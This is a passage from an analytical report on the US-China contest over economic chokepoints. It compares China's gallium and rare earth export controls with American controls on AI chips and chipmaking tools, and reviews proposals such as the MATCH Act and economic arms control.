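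China had a new reason to retaliate, as Stuttaford (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia* on the day of the rule. It has not done so through gallium, and instead extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban eight days after the rule and one day after the Megaspeed listing. But that extension ends on January 27, so Beijing can still retaliate before the American rule takes effect around the middle of February.

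### Will chip controls outlast the rare earth weapon?

*The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) concludes that if both governments had pushed their controls to the limit in 2025, America's leverage would have lasted much longer than China's. Camba judges the two chokepoints by how durable they are, how hard the goods are to replace, how precisely a government can target its controls, whether each use strengthens or weakens the chokepoint, and whether the government using it can withstand the harm at home.

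On this account, rare earth controls weaken over time because a ban raises prices, which makes new mines and refineries profitable, and governments support them with money and permits. Chip controls keep their force because each new generation of American chips leaves China's best further behind. American rules can also target only chips above a performance threshold, whereas Camba thinks a rare earth ban hurts China's own magnet makers. In August 2025, for example, a Chinese benchmark price for two magnet metals rose about 40 percent after a disruption to shipments.

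The point about aim is doubtful, because an export ban normally leaves more of a material at home, and gallium's price inside China held steady during the ban. Camba's account of how chip controls gain strength also contains a tension. In that account, Chinese customers buy weaker American chips, and the revenue pays for the research that keeps American firms ahead. But the comparison supposes a full ban, which would cut off that revenue. Camba presents the H200 licences as part of a deliberate two-tier system, while Fishman counts the easing of chip restrictions among the things Washington did under Chinese pressure.

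The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* relies less on American strength. It attributes China's position to scale, convenience and a tolerance for pollution, and notes that less than half of known reserves are in China. Even a fall in China's market share from 90 to 80 percent would mean that supply from everyone else had doubled. Companies can also do without the metals, and BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths.

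But The Economist's own example of ingenuity defeating a ban is how Huawei and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek responded to American chip controls. If bans encourage substitutes, American chip controls do too. The Economist's and Camba's arguments therefore also depend on advanced chips being much harder to replace than refined metals.

### Fishman's three tests

Fishman, who now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, offers three tests that can be used to check that claim. He considers a market a chokepoint only if one country, or a group of close allies, has a near monopoly, if buyers can't find a substitute in the short term, and if closing it hurts the target much more than whoever closes it. He applies these tests to AI chips and to rare earths as a group. The results are less uniform for gallium, the heavy rare earths and EUV lithography machines.

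| Good | Share of the leading supplier | Time or means to replace it | Who bears the cost of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | China, 99 percent of primary production | Recycled scrap and indirect imports now; recovery plants at existing alumina refineries later | Mostly the buyer: American imports were worth about $15 million in 2025 |
| Heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium | China, nearly all processing | About nine years for a typical rare earth mine; separation plants also needed | Mostly the buyer: carmakers and arms makers |
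| AI chips | Nvidia, more than 85 percent of the market | Chinese chips such as Huawei's, not yet made at scale | Chinese AI firms, but Nvidia loses sales |
| EUV machines | One Dutch company, the only supplier | No rival machine on sale | Chinese chipmakers; any lost sales fall on a Dutch firm |

Gallium passes the monopoly test more easily than any other mineral here, but it does less well on the substitution test. American factories kept running in 2025 on recycled and rerouted metal. Because gallium is a by-product, a new supplier needs extra equipment rather than a new mine. But the market is so small that private companies have little reason to invest, especially when China could resume exports and undercut them.

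Heavy rare earths pass all three tests and are China's strongest source of leverage. Camba concedes that their supply grows slowly outside China because the chemistry is complex and the markets are small. Bessent has predicted that the United States can break China's hold on the rare earth supply chain in two years, which Fishman calls optimistic.

China earned $3.4 billion from rare earth and magnet exports in 2024. To show how unequal the costs are, Fishman compares this with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30 percent of the American supply of neodymium, a light rare earth, would cut US output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. The shortages of spring 2025 did far less damage, but they temporarily closed some car plants, and that was enough to get Washington to negotiate. A ban can therefore have a political effect without causing losses as large as the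 estimate.

AI chips pass the monopoly test, but whether they pass the other two tests depends on what Chinese companies need. Huawei can replace an H20 more easily than it can replace a Blackwell chip. A ban also costs Nvidia revenue, which gives the company a reason to lobby against it. EUV machines come closest to a perfect chokepoint, and because Chinese factories cannot buy them, they also support the American position in AI chips. But the Netherlands controls their export, so the United States has this leverage only as long as the Dutch government cooperates.

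Fishman concludes that America's best chokepoints are "far harder to overcome than China's". He was answering the economist Adam Posen, who argued in 2025 that Beijing could respond to any economic weapon Washington chose with a stronger one. But Fishman also thinks Washington's great weakness is its low tolerance for economic pain. His tests measure a chokepoint's strength, and a government that gives in quickly may get little use even from a strong one.

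### How far substitution has got

Japan has been trying to reduce its reliance on Chinese rare earths for longer than any other country. After the 2010 dispute, it invested in mines abroad and built stockpiles. Its dependence on China fell from 90 to 60 percent, by The Economist's figures, but after some 15 years it still bought most of its rare earths from China.

New suppliers are appearing in several countries. The Economist counted 22 mining projects due to start by 2030. Camba lists refining or separation projects in Canada, Australia and Norway, and American government support for plants in California, Texas and Utah. Much of this capacity was still under construction or awaiting approval at the start of 2026, and Camba expects it to reduce China's advantage only if the plants reach their planned output by the early 2030s. Stocks give some buyers more time. Hyundai and Kia together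 hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars, and the Pentagon's stockpile could sustain selected defense production for several months. Gallium's record price in April 2026 is a sign that new sources had not yet made up for the missing Chinese metal.

China has also not fully replaced foreign chips with its own. It has the engineers, data and electricity for AI but still does not make advanced chips at scale, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls* (2026), a November podcast. Camba reports that Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent have postponed major training runs. Citing public data on supercomputers, Camba estimates that America has roughly five times China's total computing power for training. American and allied firms also control about 90 percent of chipmaking equipment, by Camba's figures, which makes it hard for Chinese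 factories to catch up.

Smuggling has narrowed the gap only a little. Camba cites a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whose median estimate was that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. That was 6 to 10 percent of China's AI computing capacity. The paper's estimates range from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand and exclude chips that Chinese firms rented abroad.

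Beijing nevertheless wants Chinese companies to depend less on Nvidia. According to Camba, it has signalled that it intends to limit their access to the H200, although they have no good substitute and the limits would hurt them. Such a policy would bring Huawei more customers and lead Chinese developers to write more software for its chips. Newman and Farrell expected this kind of stack-building. A Chinese stack may become good enough for most customers, at home and abroad, well before it matches Nvidia's.

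### The next year and the next decade

A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, as Ford's did in 2025, while an AI company that can't buy new chips keeps using its old ones and falls behind gradually. In a confrontation over the next year, China could therefore do visible damage sooner, and American politicians would feel it first. Washington can probably keep its existing chip controls through such a confrontation, but new ones will be harder to impose. The November rule will test this in February 2027, if it survives the trade negotiations until then.

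Over a decade, the advantage shifts towards the United States. China's hold on light rare earths should weaken as new plants open, if governments keep supporting them when Chinese prices fall. Its hold on dysprosium and terbium will last longer. The American position in AI chips will weaken too, but more slowly, because Huawei's output depends on chipmaking tools that China has not matched. Camba and The Economist are probably right that the American chokepoint will last longer than the Chinese one, although neither gives a good reason to think it is permanent.

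The weight each period deserves depends on what one expects of AI. Farrell, writing alone in the summer of 2025, described the Biden administration's chip controls as a bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. If the United States reached AGI first, and the system could improve itself, losing leverage over China later would hardly matter. Farrell doubted that AGI was close and thought the bet was going badly. AI has since advanced so quickly that his doubt about timing is now less convincing. If the next few years prove decisive, American chip controls are worth more than a ten-year comparison suggests, but China's mineral controls are also strongest in those years.

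## What do Newman and Farrell want governments to do, and who disagrees?

The United States and China can each do the other serious harm over the next few years, so both have to judge when using a chokepoint is worth the retaliation. Newman and Farrell have advised on this in three essays in *Foreign Affairs*. In 2023 they wanted Washington to understand the world economy better before it coerced anyone else. In 2025 they recommended détente and arms control. In October 2026, writing with Yeling Tan, they warned that governments were making one another less safe by all collecting chokepoints at once.

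### More knowledge, then more force

In their 2023 essay, *The New Economic Security State*, Farrell and Newman argued that the American government had plenty of ways to coerce others but too little knowledge to use them well. Its tools dated from the Cold War. The Biden administration limited investment in China under emergency legislation from the 1970s and supported critical minerals under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress had written such laws for a contest with the Soviet Union, whose economy the United States could cut off without the great damage to itself that cutting off China's would cause.

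The US government had also stopped paying attention to supply chains after the Cold War. When it began reviewing them again, it had to rely on incomplete commercial databases and on what companies reluctantly disclosed, and many companies did not know who supplied their own suppliers. A 2018 law required future administrations to restrict "emerging and foundational technologies" without naming any. Farrell and Newman feared that officials who lacked knowledge would use the tool they already had. This had happened with sanctions, which became Washington's first resort after some early successes, such as bringing Iran to negotiate over its nuclear program. Chip controls might be sensible, the two wrote, but might also provoke enough Chinese investment for Beijing to overtake the United States.

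Farrell and Newman wanted a published economic security strategy and perhaps an economic intelligence service with the standing of the existing spy agencies. A small Economic Security Council would mediate between the White House's National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy, and its economic counterpart. They also wanted the government to hire fewer economists and political scientists, and more people who understand logistics and materials. Japan had appointed a minister for economic security in 2021. The European Union was developing a tool to rank trade links by risk, which they liked because it also counted the risks of the policy response.

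Better knowledge of supply chains does not necessarily lead to restraint, because officials who map them to find American weaknesses will also find Chinese ones. Beijing could reasonably see such an agency as preparation for an attack. Farrell and Newman acknowledged a similar danger at home when they wrote that "a rogue president such as Trump" could use detailed maps of the economy to help friends and hurt enemies.

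### Détente with fewer experts

Two years later other states could retaliate, and Washington was losing expertise. Farrell and Newman (2025), in *The Weaponized World Economy*, accused the Trump administration of dismantling the agencies it needed most. They pointed to the Treasury, which runs financial sanctions, to the Commerce Department, and to the National Security Council, which is supposed to coordinate the two. In May 2025 the White House put more than 100 of the council's staff on leave.

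The evidence since then is mixed. The Commerce Department can still draft complicated controls, such as the November rule on rented chips. It has gone a year without new blacklistings, but the truce explains that at least as well as a staff shortage does. The September 2025 rule on subsidiaries fits the complaint better, because Washington's quick retreat suggests that officials had not planned for China's response.

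Farrell and Newman compared the spread of economic weapons to the spread of nuclear ones. When the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, it had to build new institutions and eventually negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. They recommended the same course now, beginning with détente, an easing of tension between countries that remain rivals. The truce that followed in the autumn is a crude form of détente, since each government has suspended published rules until a fixed date.

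### The chokepoint view

*The Chokepoint Trap*, which Farrell, Newman and Tan published on October 19, 2026, addresses other governments as well as Washington. It criticizes what they call the chokepoint view, which treats the world economy as a strategic game in which each great power tries to control as many chokepoints as possible and deny them to its adversaries. In a post about the essay, *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, Farrell (2026) says that only a decade ago most governments and businesses saw efficiency in the same supply chains.

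This view appeals to leaders who agree on little else. Farrell sees it in the Trump administration's belief that strength governs the world. He writes that the Biden administration often tried to use chokepoints for good and had trouble seeing that others might doubt its right to do so. Xi Jinping sees chokepoints as a way to resist foreign coercion and to coerce others. The European Union, by contrast, is still attached to the older way of thinking, and the division of powers between Brussels and the member states also makes it hard for the EU to build chokepoints.

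The essay's main objection is that a policy that makes sense for each country can leave all of them worse off. This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in the 1970s. One state arms out of fear, its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and arms too, and the first state is then less safe than before. David Bulman and Matt Ferchen had each already applied the idea to economic security. According to Farrell, Newman and Tan, policymakers fall into the trap because they look at "capabilities rather than strategy". They count their own leverage and their rivals' but do not ask what happens when many countries build up leverage at once.

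Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when defensive weapons look like offensive ones. By that standard, chokepoints are dangerous. A stockpile of gallium threatens nobody, but a government can use export licensing either to keep materials from foreign armies or to cut off supplies to foreign factories, and the paperwork is the same in both cases.

The argument also assumes that fear mainly drives both sides. If China restricts exports chiefly because it feels threatened, American restraint should calm it, but if Ford is right that Beijing wanted leverage all along, restraint gives it time to build more. Given China's record since 2010, both motives are probably at work, in which case restraint would reduce Chinese retaliation but would not stop China from building leverage.

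### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), a bill in Congress, shows how the dilemma works. ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV lithography machines, already cannot sell them to China, and the bill would extend the ban to many of its older DUV machines. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the bill covers immersion DUV machines and support for machines ASML has already delivered, and gives allies 150 days to align their own controls. If they refuse, Washington could apply American rules to their companies' equipment on its own, according to ifeng's *US Plans to Tighten Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the trade newspaper Digitimes. Farrell writes that the bill would also stop DUV sales by Tokyo Electron, but the Japanese company makes tools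 used alongside lithography machines, such as those that coat and etch wafers.

The bill has sponsors in both parties. Supporters argue that existing controls leave a gap because Chinese factories can expose a wafer several times on a DUV machine to print finer patterns than the machine makes in one pass. Huawei's AI chips depend on this technique. Lithography machines also need spare parts and repairs for years, so a ban on servicing would gradually weaken factories that China has already equipped, which a ban on sales cannot do. The bill would also apply to foreign suppliers, avoiding the gap that weakened the first restrictions on Huawei.

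ASML has called the bill a bad idea that would speed up China's own toolmaking. The company has a financial reason to oppose it, since China provides about 20 percent of its sales this year, according to ifeng, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. But Chinese newspapers and party documents did turn towards self-reliance after the bans on ZTE and Huawei, and Chinese toolmakers would gain customers if they lost their foreign rivals. The Dutch government rejects the bill's reach over Dutch companies. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the parliament wrote to Congress in early December that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect.

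In late November Congress was still negotiating the text, with a plan to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill. If it became law at the end of December and the 150 days started then, allies would have until about the end of May 2027.

China could retaliate much sooner. Gideon Lewis-Kraus of *The New Yorker*, whom Farrell quotes, writes that if ASML stopped selling DUV machines, the Chinese might deny it "crucial rare-earth metals". Beijing could do this without a new law, by approving fewer applications under the licensing rules of April 2025. ASML, whose machines need rare earth magnets, would be an obvious target, and China had already punished other European entities in July 2026.

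Members of Congress could then treat the retaliation as proof that America needs more chokepoints, while Chinese officials would conclude from the bill that it is unsafe to depend on even older machines. Both would have some justification. The Netherlands would bear much of the harm from a contest it did not start, and in 2019 Farrell and Newman most feared losing allies of this kind. During the Cold War, Washington coordinated export controls with its allies through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on CoCom's lessons, concludes that effective controls on China are harder to design than those on the Soviet bloc were.

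The case for risking Chinese retaliation is stronger for the MATCH Act than it was for the limits on the H20 chip, because China is furthest from having a substitute for chipmaking tools. But lasting controls require Dutch cooperation, which the bill tries to get through threats.

### Fighting better, or depending less

Fishman accepts much of Newman and Farrell's diagnosis. *The Age of Economic Warfare* describes an "accelerating economic arms race" in which every American president this century has imposed sanctions at roughly twice the rate of the one before. The number of new trade restrictions worldwide more than tripled between 2019 and 2024. But Fishman blames a mismatch between today's politics and an economy designed for the 1990s, when Washington had no serious rival. He argues that governments will keep breaking up that economy until they build a different order, which could be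 managed globalization, competing blocs or pure deal-making.

If Fishman is right, American restraint would not end the race, so he wants the United States to prepare for it by learning to fight economic wars more skilfully. Under his three tests for a chokepoint, officials would leave alone the markets in which America merely leads, and his worry about Washington's low tolerance for pain is a reason to prepare the public and industry before a fight. Farrell and Newman could agree with both points, which resemble their own 2023 advice. But they disagree with him about the result, because if Beijing hired equally skilful people, each side would find the other's weak points faster.

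Eyck Freymann, a China specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, puts the emphasis on depending less. Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026), in *Critical Conditions*, a guide for American and allied officials, also think that finding chokepoints is not enough, because a list of them doesn't tell a government which ones matter most or what to do about them. They propose four steps:

1. Map where each stage of production and each use of a good takes place.
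2. Ask whether any country involved has both the ability and the motive to exploit its position.
3. Ask whether any other country involved is weak enough for an adversary to coerce or sabotage.
4. Estimate how quickly supply and demand would adapt if someone cut off the good.

On these criteria heavy rare earths rank above gallium, which buyers have managed to recycle and reroute. The third step covers cases such as the Netherlands, which does not want to cut off American chipmakers but which China can pressure. Bromley and colleagues want governments to intervene in markets as briefly and narrowly as possible, partly because voters will accept only limited costs for security. Intervention may be hard to keep brief and narrow for new refineries that Chinese producers can undercut.

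In *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Teer (2026) expects policies that only subsidize new supply to fail. He wants allies to protect demand too, because a new refinery needs customers who won't return to cheaper Chinese metal. He also wants "joint economic deterrence", in which allies would answer Chinese coercion together. Allies can begin this without Beijing's consent, which is an advantage over Farrell and Newman's détente.

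### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

A government can scrap its own missiles under an arms treaty, but Nvidia and ASML belong to their shareholders, and ASML is under Dutch jurisdiction, so Washington and Beijing could not trade ASML away. They could trade only rules, such as how far each country's export controls reach into third countries. Lewis-Kraus recounts a thought experiment by European researchers in which the Pentagon comes to regard losing control of ASML's machines as a danger comparable to nuclear proliferation and tries to impose joint governance on the company. It gives some idea of what treating a private firm as a strategic weapon could involve. Benschop, an ASML vice-president, told Lewis-Kraus that he thought "I don't want to be choked" when he learned the term "choke point."

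Chokepoints also weaken with use, because each closure gives buyers a reason to find another supplier, whereas a nuclear arsenal can deter for decades without being fired. Froman (2026), in *America is risking its biggest asset*, advises governments to use chokepoints sparingly. The economic case for restraint is stronger than the nuclear one in this respect, because a government that holds back preserves its leverage. But if a chokepoint is weakening anyway, the government has a reason to use it sooner. As new rare earth plants open abroad, Beijing may prefer to use its leverage while it still has some.

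The comparison with arms control is weakest on verification. Inspectors can count missile silos, and anyone can check whether China has suspended a published rule, but outsiders cannot easily tell why an export licence is slow, as AXT's missing permits for gallium arsenide showed. An economic arms control agreement would work best if it covered things outsiders can see, such as published rules, deadlines for licensing decisions and notice before new controls.

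The diversification that Freymann and Teer want could make the next few years less stable, even if it makes the West safer later. If Washington holds back from tightening chip controls because it needs Chinese rare earths, a successful American mining program would remove that restraint, and Chinese officials have reason to fear it. Washington and Moscow limited missile defenses in 1972 because of a similar concern that a country safe from retaliation might be readier to strike.

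The National Interest's *The Case for Economic Arms Control* adds that the number of countries involved makes agreement difficult. It describes a world of several great powers and shifting coalitions, in which a trading partner may become an enemy. The main nuclear treaties had to satisfy two parties, whereas an agreement on chokepoints would at least have to take account of the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan.

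Farrell, Newman and Tan's complaint about capabilities and strategy is their best answer to people who would rather build leverage than limit it, because a country can have stronger chokepoints than all its rivals and still end up less secure. They also don't ask any country to give up its leverage unilaterally. In 2023 Farrell and Newman wrote that the European Union would almost certainly have to develop and use more coercion, since threats deter only if others believe them. Their position is therefore closer to Teer's than the word "détente" suggests. But the 2026 essay's reasoning implies that Beijing would see a stronger Europe as another threat to prepare for.
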